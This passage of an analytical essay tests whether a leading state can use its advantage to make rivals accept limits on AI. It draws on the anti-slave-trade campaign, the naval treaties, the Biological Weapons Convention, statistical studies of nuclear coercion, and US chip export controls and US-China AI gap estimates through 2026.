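Many governments agreed in principle to end the trade but refused at least one of these terms. Slavers switched to whichever flag still protected them, and took an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850.

### Force worked on Brazil but not on the United States

Britain was much rougher with weaker states. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. Parliament authorised the same treatment of Brazilian ships in 1845. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil passed an effective ban on the slave trade that September, and the trade there had almost ended by 1853.

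Defense.info's *When a Navy Draws Moral Lines at Sea* (2026) concludes that written rules need warships to enforce them. Brazil's experience partly supports this, but *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) points out that the country had already banned the slave trade in 1831, with no effect. Its government was then too weak to enforce the ban. By 1850 it was strong enough, and its ministers feared that a conflict with Britain would ruin commerce, encourage slave revolts and leave Brazil exposed in a coming war with Argentina. The British navy could give the government a reason to act, but only Brazilian officials could police the whole country. China's government could certainly enforce limits on its own AI laboratories, so the harder problem would be giving it a reason to do so.

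The patrols alone achieved fairly little. The navy seized about 1,600 ships and freed 150,000 people, while slavers carried roughly 2.1 million across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. In research summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan find that the patrols occupied more than 14% of the fleet at their peak but had at best a modest effect, and that the large drop in the trade came with Brazil's law. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with about 80% of the trade's elimination, but their figure includes the pressure on Brazil and Cuba.

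Britain also undermined its own campaign against the slave trade in 1846, when Parliament made sugar cheaper for consumers by ending the extra duties on foreign imports. Planters in Brazil and Cuba grew more sugar and bought more slaves, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa. A state trying to restrain dangerous AI abroad could make the same mistake if its own companies bought the products of that AI.

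France and the United States were much harder for Britain to influence. France accepted mutual searches in 1831, but they caused such anger there that Britain had to agree to suspend them in 1845. France freed its slaves three years later because of its own revolution, with little help from British pressure.

The United States had banned slave imports from 1808, but it would not let British officers search ships under its flag. Carlisle, in *The Right of Search Controversies, 1839-1842 and 1857-1858*, shows how much national honour mattered. British searches had helped cause the War of 1812, and new ones in 1841 led to talk of another war. An American inquiry in 1850 found that nine out of ten American-flagged ships the British had detained were slavers. After more searches caused an outcry in 1858, Britain acknowledged that it had no right of search in peacetime. It suggested sending a naval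 boat alongside a suspicious ship to ask the crew to hand down its papers, but the United States refused even that.

Britain got its treaty in 1862, after more than half a century, when the Americans agreed to mutual searches in the middle of their civil war. By then the United States needed Britain to stay out of the war, and the Federal Judicial Center notes that President Lincoln badly wanted to keep it from joining the Confederate side.

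For the second and fourth steps, the slave trade was much like nuclear nonproliferation, in which the leader could coerce weak states but not strong ones. Britain also had two advantages that a leader in AI would lack. Slave ships had to cross the open sea, where the British navy could reach them, and no great power thought its survival depended on the trade.

### How HMS Dreadnought reset Britain's lead

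At the start of the twentieth century, Britain aimed to have as many battleships as the next two naval powers combined. In December 1906 it brought into service HMS Dreadnought, which could outfight any other battleship afloat, including Britain's own. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, while most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster.

Britain had more than twice as many older battleships as Germany, but they now counted for much less. A challenger could concentrate on the new type, of which Britain had only one, rather than catch up with decades of British shipbuilding.

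Admiral John Fisher, who pushed the design through, had a good defence, because American and Japanese designers were already working on similar ships and the old fleet would soon have lost much of its value anyway. Going first gave Britain a lead of almost three years over Germany, which had no comparable ship in service until October 1909. A leader in AI could face the same choice if it found a training method that needed far fewer chips. Using the method might put it further ahead for a while, but once rivals copied it, a large stock of chips would be worth less.

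Germany's naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted a fleet large enough to make Britain afraid of fighting it. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year. British officials suspected that it was secretly building even faster, and in 1909 their government decided to order eight ships instead of the four it had first planned. By 1912 Germany had far fewer large ships than they had feared. This was a security dilemma, made worse by secrecy, because Britain depended on imported food and thought it needed command of the sea, but the same command would let it cut off German trade.

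In 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss a slowdown in naval building. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and the British refused. Germany soon shifted military spending toward its army, and by 1914 Britain had about 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17.

Britain therefore managed the first step, keeping its lead, but it couldn't use that lead to get Germany to agree to limit its fleet. Fear of the German fleet also pushed Britain closer to France and Russia, Germany's opponents on land. Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the First World War, but the race didn't make Britain safe enough to stay out of the war.

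### Why the United States accepted limits on battleships

After the First World War, the United States was the country best able to outbuild the others. It had a huge programme of battleships and battlecruisers under way, while Britain was deep in debt and Japan was spending nearly a third of its government budget on its navy. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes invited the naval powers to a conference in Washington. He opened it on 12 November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of which were still under construction. He also named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped.

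The five powers signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. It set these limits on the total tonnage of capital ships that each could have once it had replaced its older ones:

| Country | Limit in tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years. The three largest navies also had to dispose of every capital ship, finished or unfinished, that was not on an agreed list. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) puts the total disposed of at more than 1.6 million tons.

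The United States could afford the largest fleet in the world, but Congress didn't want to pay for it, so Hughes was giving up some ships that Congress might have cancelled anyway. The other governments couldn't count on Congress cancelling them, so the unfinished ships still gave him leverage. The treaty gave the United States equality with Britain and a clear advantage over Japan at a much lower cost than building the largest fleet. A related agreement ended the alliance between Britain and Japan, which had worried American planners.

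Japan's navy wanted 70% of American tonnage. American codebreakers learned from Japan's telegrams that its delegates could accept 60%, so Hughes held out for that figure. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who headed the delegation, saw that limits could help Japan because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. The United States also promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam. Without strong bases there, an American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan, so Japan could feel fairly safe with the smaller navy.

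This is the best historical example of bargaining from strength over weapons. The Americans got real limits from their strongest competitors within three months, partly because everyone knew what they could build. In return, they accepted equality with Britain and destroyed their own ships alongside everyone else's, whereas under the Baruch Plan they would have kept their bombs until a system of control was working. The deal supports the claim that a lead can help in negotiations, but not that a state can stay far ahead and set limits for others.

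### How the naval limits ended

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Governments had to tell each other when they started a replacement ship and how large it would be. A battleship spent years in a shipyard, where foreign officers and journalists could follow its progress, so a government could hardly build an extra one in secret. Smaller violations were easier to hide. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers, for example, were well above their 10,000-ton limit.

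The treaty hadn't limited the number of cruisers, so the competition moved to cruisers. A conference in 1927 failed to stop it. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, limited the American, British and Japanese totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also extended the ban on starting new capital ships to the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Limits on AI chips could similarly lead developers to work harder on algorithms that need less computing.

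Many Japanese naval officers thought the London terms were humiliating. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had accepted them, and Hamaguchi died the next year. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931 and gained influence at home. Japan then demanded limits equal to those of the United States and Britain, and both refused. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the treaty's limits expired at the end of 1936.

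The United States, Britain and France signed another treaty in 1936 without Japan. It limited guns to 14 inches, rising to 16 if any signatory of the Washington Treaty failed to accept the lower limit by April 1937. Japan didn't accept the lower limit, and by the end of 1937 it was secretly building the Yamato, which had 18.1-inch guns and was nearly twice the old size limit for battleships.

Critics of the Washington Treaty argue that it let Japan dominate the western Pacific. They have a point about the bases, but the United States was responsible for some of its own weakness. Until 1934 Congress didn't fund all the ships the treaties allowed, so Japan's navy was stronger relative to America's than the treaty ratios provided for. The treaty saved every member a great deal of money for nearly 15 years. It lasted as long as Japan's leaders thought it served them, and the Americans had no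 good way to hold them to it afterwards.

### Giving up biological weapons first

By the late 1960s the US Army had weapons containing anthrax and tularemia bacteria, two toxins, and three microbes meant to incapacitate people, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The Pentagon said it needed such weapons to match the Soviet Union, Time's *Banning the Germs* reported at the time. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon overruled the Pentagon, renouncing biological weapons, ordering the destruction of the stocks and limiting future research to defence.

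A government review had found that the weapons offered no important military advantage. They were slow and hard to control, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. They were also cheap enough that a poor country might use them to threaten a rich one. A worldwide ban therefore suited the United States, which gave up much less than Britain had when it left the slave trade.

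Nixon also supported a British draft treaty banning biological weapons. In a statement held in Harvard's Meselson Archive, he promised to seek changes to ensure it included "necessary safeguards". The Soviet Union had wanted one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

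The finished convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union ratified the convention while secretly expanding its own programme. Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the government set up in the early 1970s. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, and some tried to engineer bacteria to resist antibiotics. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

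American intelligence suspected a violation but couldn't prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and saw signs of weapons work, which their hosts denied. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The convention allowed defensive research, which uses many of the same microbes and machines as weapons work. The United States converted part of its main biological weapons centre to cancer research, but this couldn't prove that it had no secret laboratory elsewhere.

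Nixon's decision still helped produce a treaty that most countries have joined, and today no government openly claims to have biological weapons. The United States also lost little from the Soviet deception, because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the American example did not restrain the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, which may have seen it as a chance to get ahead.

Inspections would have made cheating riskier, though they might not have stopped it. A plant that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and its staff can clean up before inspectors arrive. A country that paused its most advanced AI work alone, hoping others would follow, would face the same problem. It might persuade allies and make reckless development less respectable, but it couldn't tell whether a rival had paused. It would also be giving up something far more valuable than biological weapons, which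 the government that renounced them considered nearly useless.

### Comparing the price and the results

| | Slave trade | Battleships | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the leader paid** | About 1.8% of national income a year and 5,000 lives | The chance to have the largest fleet | Weapons of little military use |
| **Did the strongest rivals comply?** | France and the United States resisted searches for decades | Britain and Japan mostly did, until Japan left | The Soviet Union signed and cheated |
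| **How others checked** | Searches at sea and joint courts | Notices between governments and a view of the shipyards | No routine checks |
| **How long the limit lasted** | It took 60 years to achieve and has largely held since | Nearly 15 years | Since 1975, with large-scale Soviet cheating until about 1992 |

A leader's sacrifice did not by itself make its strongest rivals comply. Britain sacrificed by far the most, yet France and the United States refused for decades to let it search their ships. The Americans had the most success in 1922, when their rivals also wanted to save money, could see what everyone was building, and got limits on the American fleet in return.

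A similar AI agreement would have to cover things that other countries can count, such as large data centres. It could allow the United States more computing power than China, much as Japan accepted 60% of the American tonnage. But Japan accepted the smaller fleet partly because the Americans agreed not to fortify the islands from which they could most easily attack it. China would need a comparable reason to feel safe with less computing power than the United States.

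## What statistics show about coercion by stronger states

Individual cases such as the Baruch Plan and the Washington Treaty support opposite conclusions. Some political scientists have tried to get around this by collecting every threat or crisis they can find and checking whether the stronger side got its way. Most of this work is about nuclear weapons, and it mainly tests the second step of the primacy argument (a lead gives power over rivals) and the fourth (rivals comply).

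### Do nuclear weapons make threats work?

One reason to expect stronger states to prevail in nuclear crises is that the weaker side would fare worse if a crisis ended in nuclear war, so it has more reason to back down, as Carnegie Endowment (2023) summarizes the argument.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested it on compellent threats, which demand a change. Scholars had neglected these threats. *Militarized Compellent Threats* describes a search of security journals from 1960 to 2006 that found 152 articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and four with "compellence" or "compellent". Sechser therefore built a new dataset of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded something and threatened force. Several states sometimes made a threat together, so the dataset contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them.

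*Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

| Who made the threat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A state with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| A state without them | 32% |
| A state with nuclear weapons, against a target without them | 16% |
| All other threats | 33% |

Nuclear states might have succeeded less often because they picked harder disputes, so Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, past conflict, the stakes and shows of force. The estimated chance of success was still lower for nuclear challengers, at 29% compared with 41% for others. That gap could be due to chance, so they conclude that nuclear weapons add little to a threat, not that they weaken it. The result was similar when they compared arsenal sizes, and when they also counted as successes threats that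 won only some of the demands or led to fewer than 100 deaths.

They give three reasons why nuclear threats may fail to coerce other states. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city but can't capture it or free a hostage. Using one would turn most of the world against the user. A state making a demand rarely has its own survival at stake, so its target doubts that it would use a nuclear weapon. North Korea refused to hand over the captured American ship Pueblo in 1968, and Iran refused to release the American embassy hostages in 1979, though neither would have given up much by agreeing.

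In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He used the International Crisis Behavior database to study 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises since 1945. The side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional strength, the stakes and whether a state could retaliate after a first strike. He thinks a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to run more risk of one, so its opponent gives way first.

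### Why the two studies disagree

Kroenig's data and Sechser and Fuhrmann's mostly cover different cases. Kroenig looks only at nuclear powers facing each other, while Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists contain only seven threats by one nuclear power against another. Three of the seven worked, a higher success rate than nuclear states had against non-nuclear states, but seven cases are too few to base a strategy on.

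Many of the crises in Kroenig's source database also involved no coercive threat. An analysis cited by Sechser and Fuhrmann found none in about 85% of the entries. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew in American aircraft to rescue civilians held by rebels in the Congo, and the Soviet Union condemned the operation. The database records a US victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had demanded anything of the other.

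The two sides also measure different outcomes. Studies based on crises often treat the 1991 Gulf War as an American success because the coalition won. Sechser and Fuhrmann treat the ultimatum to Iraq as a failure because Iraq ignored it and the coalition had to fight. Their measure is usually more relevant to AI, since a leading state that has to bomb a rival's data centres hasn't persuaded the rival to accept limits.

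Success rates also depend on how a study counts crises that nobody clearly wins. If the stronger side wins three crises out of ten, the weaker side wins one, and six end in a compromise, the stronger side has won 30% of all the crises but 75% of those with a winner. Sechser and Fuhrmann's main test counts a compromise as a failed threat, which lowers the success rate for everyone.

Kroenig's result is also fragile. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed his data and called the finding "extremely unrobust" because it depended heavily on the coding of cases and the choice of statistical model. They found too little evidence that a larger arsenal helps, and they think it matters more whether a state's weapons could survive an attack. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald offer the more general explanation that nuclear crises don't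 all work in the same way, so the answer depends on which crises a researcher includes.

### Counting only real nuclear threats

In *Compelling with the Bomb?* (2024), Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser argue that both camps have been studying the wrong thing, because a threat by a nuclear state isn't necessarily a nuclear threat. By their count, only 12% of the threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data and 17% of Kroenig's pairs involved a nuclear threat.

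They searched for cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use nuclear weapons. They found ten such threats, of which three plausibly worked:

- The United States demanded Japan's surrender in August 1945, after bombing Hiroshima.
- The United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962. Downes and Glaser think both sides achieved something in this crisis.
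- The Soviet Union pressed China to return to border talks in 1969. An earlier threat that year had failed.

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, published in *Security Studies* in 2026, argues that most governments know roughly how strong their opponent is before a crisis starts. Those that are too weak, or don't care enough, stay out or give way early. The ones that remain tend to be well matched in strength and determination combined, so comparing their warhead counts doesn't predict who will win. An arsenal should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, because the target hasn't already taken it into account. The paper's clearest example is Japan in 1945.

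Ruiz and Preble (2026) are more dismissive in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*. They argue that supporters of nuclear superiority confuse deterrence with compellence and expect weapons built to prevent a catastrophe to win political concessions. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats successful deterrence as proof that the leading state can give orders. But Downes and Glaser's three successes are hard to reconcile with the view that nuclear threats never compel anyone. The evidence that a bigger arsenal brings obedience is weak, and ten cases are too few to settle much.

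### The threats nobody had to make

All these counts have a deeper problem, a selection effect, because the cases researchers can see differ systematically from those they can't. If weak states give way before anyone threatens them, the record contains mainly the stubborn ones.

Suppose 100 governments could start a nuclear weapons programme, and the leading state has threatened to punish any that does. Seventy never start one. The other 30 do, the leading state punishes all of them, and three end their programmes. A researcher who studies only the punishments finds a success rate of 10%, although 73 of the 100 governments have no programme.

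But 73% would be too high, because some of the 70 never wanted a bomb. If 50 of them didn't, the leader's policy stopped 23 of the 50 governments that did, or 46%. The researcher has to estimate what each government would have done without the threat to get that figure, because archives don't record it.

A strong state may also demand more. If a weak state demands one island and a strong state demands five, and each succeeds half the time, their success rates are the same but the strong state gains five times as much. Selection can also inflate a strong state's success rate, because a leading state that expects a refusal may make no demand, and the demands most likely to fail then never enter the data.

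Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for a hidden nuclear advantage in two ways. They checked whether nuclear states made threats over bigger issues, and found that 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or a country's leadership, compared with 72% for other states. They also used a model that estimates both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat succeeds. They found no hidden advantage either way, though no test can fully account for concessions that left no record.

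Downes and Glaser doubt that many nuclear threats worked without being observed. A government that fears a threat has good reason to wait, because the threat may never come and the government can usually still concede if it does. They also think concessions large enough to matter would be easy to spot. This is convincing for concessions such as giving up a province, but less so for weapons programmes, because outsiders are unlikely to notice when a government decides not to build a laboratory.

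### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Nuclear programmes provide the best evidence of this hidden influence. In Nicholas Miller's study of American sanctions, those imposed on existing programmes stopped only three of 22, or about 14%, according to a discussion by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) of his book *Stopping the Bomb*.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this figure leaves out most of the effect. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions believable. Using worldwide data from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that states that depended heavily on the United States then became less likely to start a programme. The governments that still tried were mostly isolated and had less to lose, which is why sanctions usually failed against them. According to Brown University, nearly a dozen countries started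 programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the following decades.

In Miller's theory, sanctions can still stop an existing programme if they come as a surprise, which can happen in two ways. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the American laws existed, so they hadn't expected the penalties. Iraq, and Iran for a time, backed down after more countries joined the sanctions than they had probably expected.

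Other scholars have suggested explanations besides Miller's. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and Fuhrmann, who reviewed Miller's book, asks how much of the change was due to the treaty rather than to American law. Julia Macdonald notes that the main exporters began restricting nuclear technology at about the same time. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects Soviet help. So it is fairly clear that dependent states held back, but much less clear how much of their restraint was due to American threats alone.

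The target also has to believe that the sanctions will end if it complies. Miller (2019) therefore recommends prompt and substantial relief, and suggests that the United States should sometimes lift penalties for other disputes as well. After the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran had little reason to trust a promise of relief.

### When states attack nuclear facilities

States sometimes go beyond threats and use military force. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In a longer survey, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen times that someone targeted the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons.

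Fuhrmann and Kreps expected states to be more likely to attack when they thought the other government might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive, and the data supported this. They found no support for the common belief that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. States accepted serious consequences if they thought the danger was great enough. According to FORRT, a group that tracks replications, Fox and colleagues later reran part of the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict. This rules out an error in that calculation, but not a poor choice of model.

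Iran's recent history fits the finding quite well. Anderson and colleagues describe how, during Trump's first term, the United States repeatedly backed away from escalation because of the damage Iranian retaliation might do. In one case Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, leaving 110 with brain injuries, and Trump chose not to respond with force. Yet in June 2025 the United States joined the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites.

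This suggests a risk in the fourth step of the primacy argument, because a rival that thinks an American AI project threatens its survival may attack even if it expects to suffer for it. But the states that were attacked in this research couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China could.

There have been too few attacks on nuclear programmes for good statistics on what happens afterwards. Several hit the same two countries, Iraq and Iran, and some took place during wars that would have disrupted the programme anyway. The individual histories of Osirak and the Iranian plants are still a better guide, and both suggest that bombing destroys equipment faster than it persuades a government to give up its programme.

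### Do arms races lead to war?

The longest-running statistical debate in this field is about arms races. In 1979 Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Critics soon pointed out that Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of countries when he calculated the 82% and 4% rates, so a single war could count several times. In 1983, Paul Diehl recounted the cases with a different measure of arms races. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that about three-quarters of the wars were not preceded by one.

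Susan Sample reexamined the question in the 1990s and found that military build-ups did make disputes between great powers more likely to escalate, but mainly before the nuclear age. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) studied long-running rivalries and identified arms races without first looking for a dispute. They too found that arms races made conflict more likely.

The link between arms races and war is probably real, though far weaker than Wallace found, and researchers can't easily tell what causes what. States that expect a war buy weapons, so a race can be a symptom of the hostility that later leads to fighting. The weaker link after 1945 supports Fearon's view that nuclear weapons make great powers cautious. These studies measure military spending and weapons, and none covers a race in which the runner-up expects to permanently lose its ability to defend itself.

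### A demand to stop AI development

The strong version of primacy would require the leading state to make another great power stop a programme which that power considers vital. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of threats by nuclear states include no case quite like this. The closest is the demand that Iraq let weapons inspectors back in, which worked in 1997 and failed in 1998.

The three successful threats against nuclear-armed states all concerned something outside the target's own territory. The Soviet Union told Britain to leave the Suez Canal region in 1956, and the United States told the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962 and to stop building a submarine base there in 1970. The Suez case is doubtful, because Downes and Glaser think Britain withdrew for other reasons. A demand that China close its best AI laboratories would be different, because China would be giving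 up the capability itself, whereas the Soviet Union could keep the missiles it removed from Cuba.

Miller's results are also discouraging about China, which already has advanced AI programmes, but more encouraging about smaller countries that have not started and rely on American trade or protection. A credible threat could keep many of these countries from ever trying, though few people would notice its success.

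Defenders of primacy can reasonably object that a lead in AI wouldn't have the weaknesses of a nuclear arsenal. A leader with much better cyberweapons might be able to shut down a data centre without killing anyone, so its threat would be easier to believe. It might also think that a rival's uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger its own survival, and Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats could work when the stakes are that high. These are good reasons not to apply the 20% success rate directly to AI, but they aren't evidence of a higher rate, because the rival's stakes would be just as high, and a government that expects cyberattacks can build defences and keep copies of its models elsewhere.

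The surprise cases come closest to what Aschenbrenner has in mind. A state that suddenly revealed an overwhelming capability might get concessions that its rivals would have refused a year earlier. But Japan in August 1945 had almost lost the war and had no atomic bombs, whereas China could answer an ultimatum with a nuclear threat. The leading state would also have to keep its project secret until the last moment, which Katzke and Futerman doubt it could do.

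## Chip export controls as a live attempt to constrain a rival

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to keep China's AI laboratories short of chips. It has never ordered China to close the laboratories, and the controls don't require China's consent. In the 1940s, General Groves tried to keep the Soviet Union short of uranium, but failed because the Soviets found their own. The chip controls mainly test the first two steps of the primacy argument, that a leader can keep its lead and that the lead gives it power over rivals.

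### Why chips are the main lever

Developers train a large model on thousands of specialised chips at once, and they need more chips to run it for customers. They also need researchers, data and electricity, but China has plenty of all three. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Senate testimony on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. He thought that China meaningfully lagged only in making AI chips at scale.

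Several countries contribute to each chip. Nvidia and other American companies design the best ones, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits.

China can't legally buy those machines. Its factories can print fairly fine circuits with older equipment by going over each layer several times, but this is slow and ruins more chips. Anthropic adds that China can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, which keeps a processor supplied with data. So China produces far fewer AI chips than the US, and the ones it makes are weaker.

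The United States needs its allies for this strategy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is strongly critical of the controls, says the first rules dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the contest, and that both still resisted parts of them in 2025. If the two countries resumed selling China advanced chipmaking equipment, American rules alone would achieve much less.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

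The American government has mostly tightened the controls, with some reversals:

- **October 2022.** The Commerce Department requires licences for selling China high-end chips, chip design software and advanced chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Export Control*, a commentary from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that officials would refuse some of these licences by default.
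- **October 2023.** New rules make it harder to get around the controls legally, and more allies now have similar ones. The think tank CNAS (2023) warns that access to cloud computing remains unresolved.
- **December 2024.** The government adds 140 companies and other organisations to its trade blacklist, as described in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.
- **January 2025.** The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May the Trump administration says it won't enforce the rule.
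- **April 2025.** The government bans sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the earlier limits. It reverses the ban in July.
- **December 2025.** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.
- **January 2026.** The House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use of chips under export controls, according to the trade lawyer Wise (2026).
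- **November 2026.** A rule on remote access to data centres takes effect on the 19th.

Until the US issued an interim final rule on remote access to GPUs, American law controlled the sale of chips but didn't clearly cover renting them, so a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to buy. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the change in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence for AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

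The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so a data centre can offer these customers the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s before the rule applies. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work across connected buildings. Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

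The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on. Some American companies are exempt.

The US government has not always been eager to enforce its controls. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary complained that the department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National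 Security Council wrote and directed the new rule.

### The gap in compute

Anthropic cites an analysis that estimates Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Google and Amazon add to the American total with their own AI chips.

Anthropic also cites a study that predicts the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. The comparison with Huawei leaves out chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent. Neither figure measures how much compute Chinese laboratories have now.

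Even Anthropic's own estimates vary widely. Chhabra testified that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies probably made about 100 times as many of them. Multiplying the two gives an advantage of 400 to 1, which is 16 times the figure for Nvidia and Huawei that Anthropic used five months later. The estimates cover different years and companies, which may explain some of the gap, but all these numbers are best treated as rough, especially as they come from a company that wants tighter controls.

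More independent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing developers used to train their models. It estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It estimates that two American models released that summer used far more, about 16 times as much for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 120 times as much for xAI's Grok 4, but labels both American figures speculative. These estimates also measure the computing used for one model, not how many chips a country has. Still, they suggest that the American advantage was large even while Chinese companies had access to smuggled and rented chips.

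### The gap in models

The gap in what the models can do is much smaller. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score and measures how long Chinese models take to match earlier American ones. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a new DeepSeek model and found that it trailed the US frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

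Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares the hacking ability of closed models with that of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the US and China. AISI's newest results are in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Gap |
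|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) and Claude Mythos 5 (June) at hacking | About 4 months |

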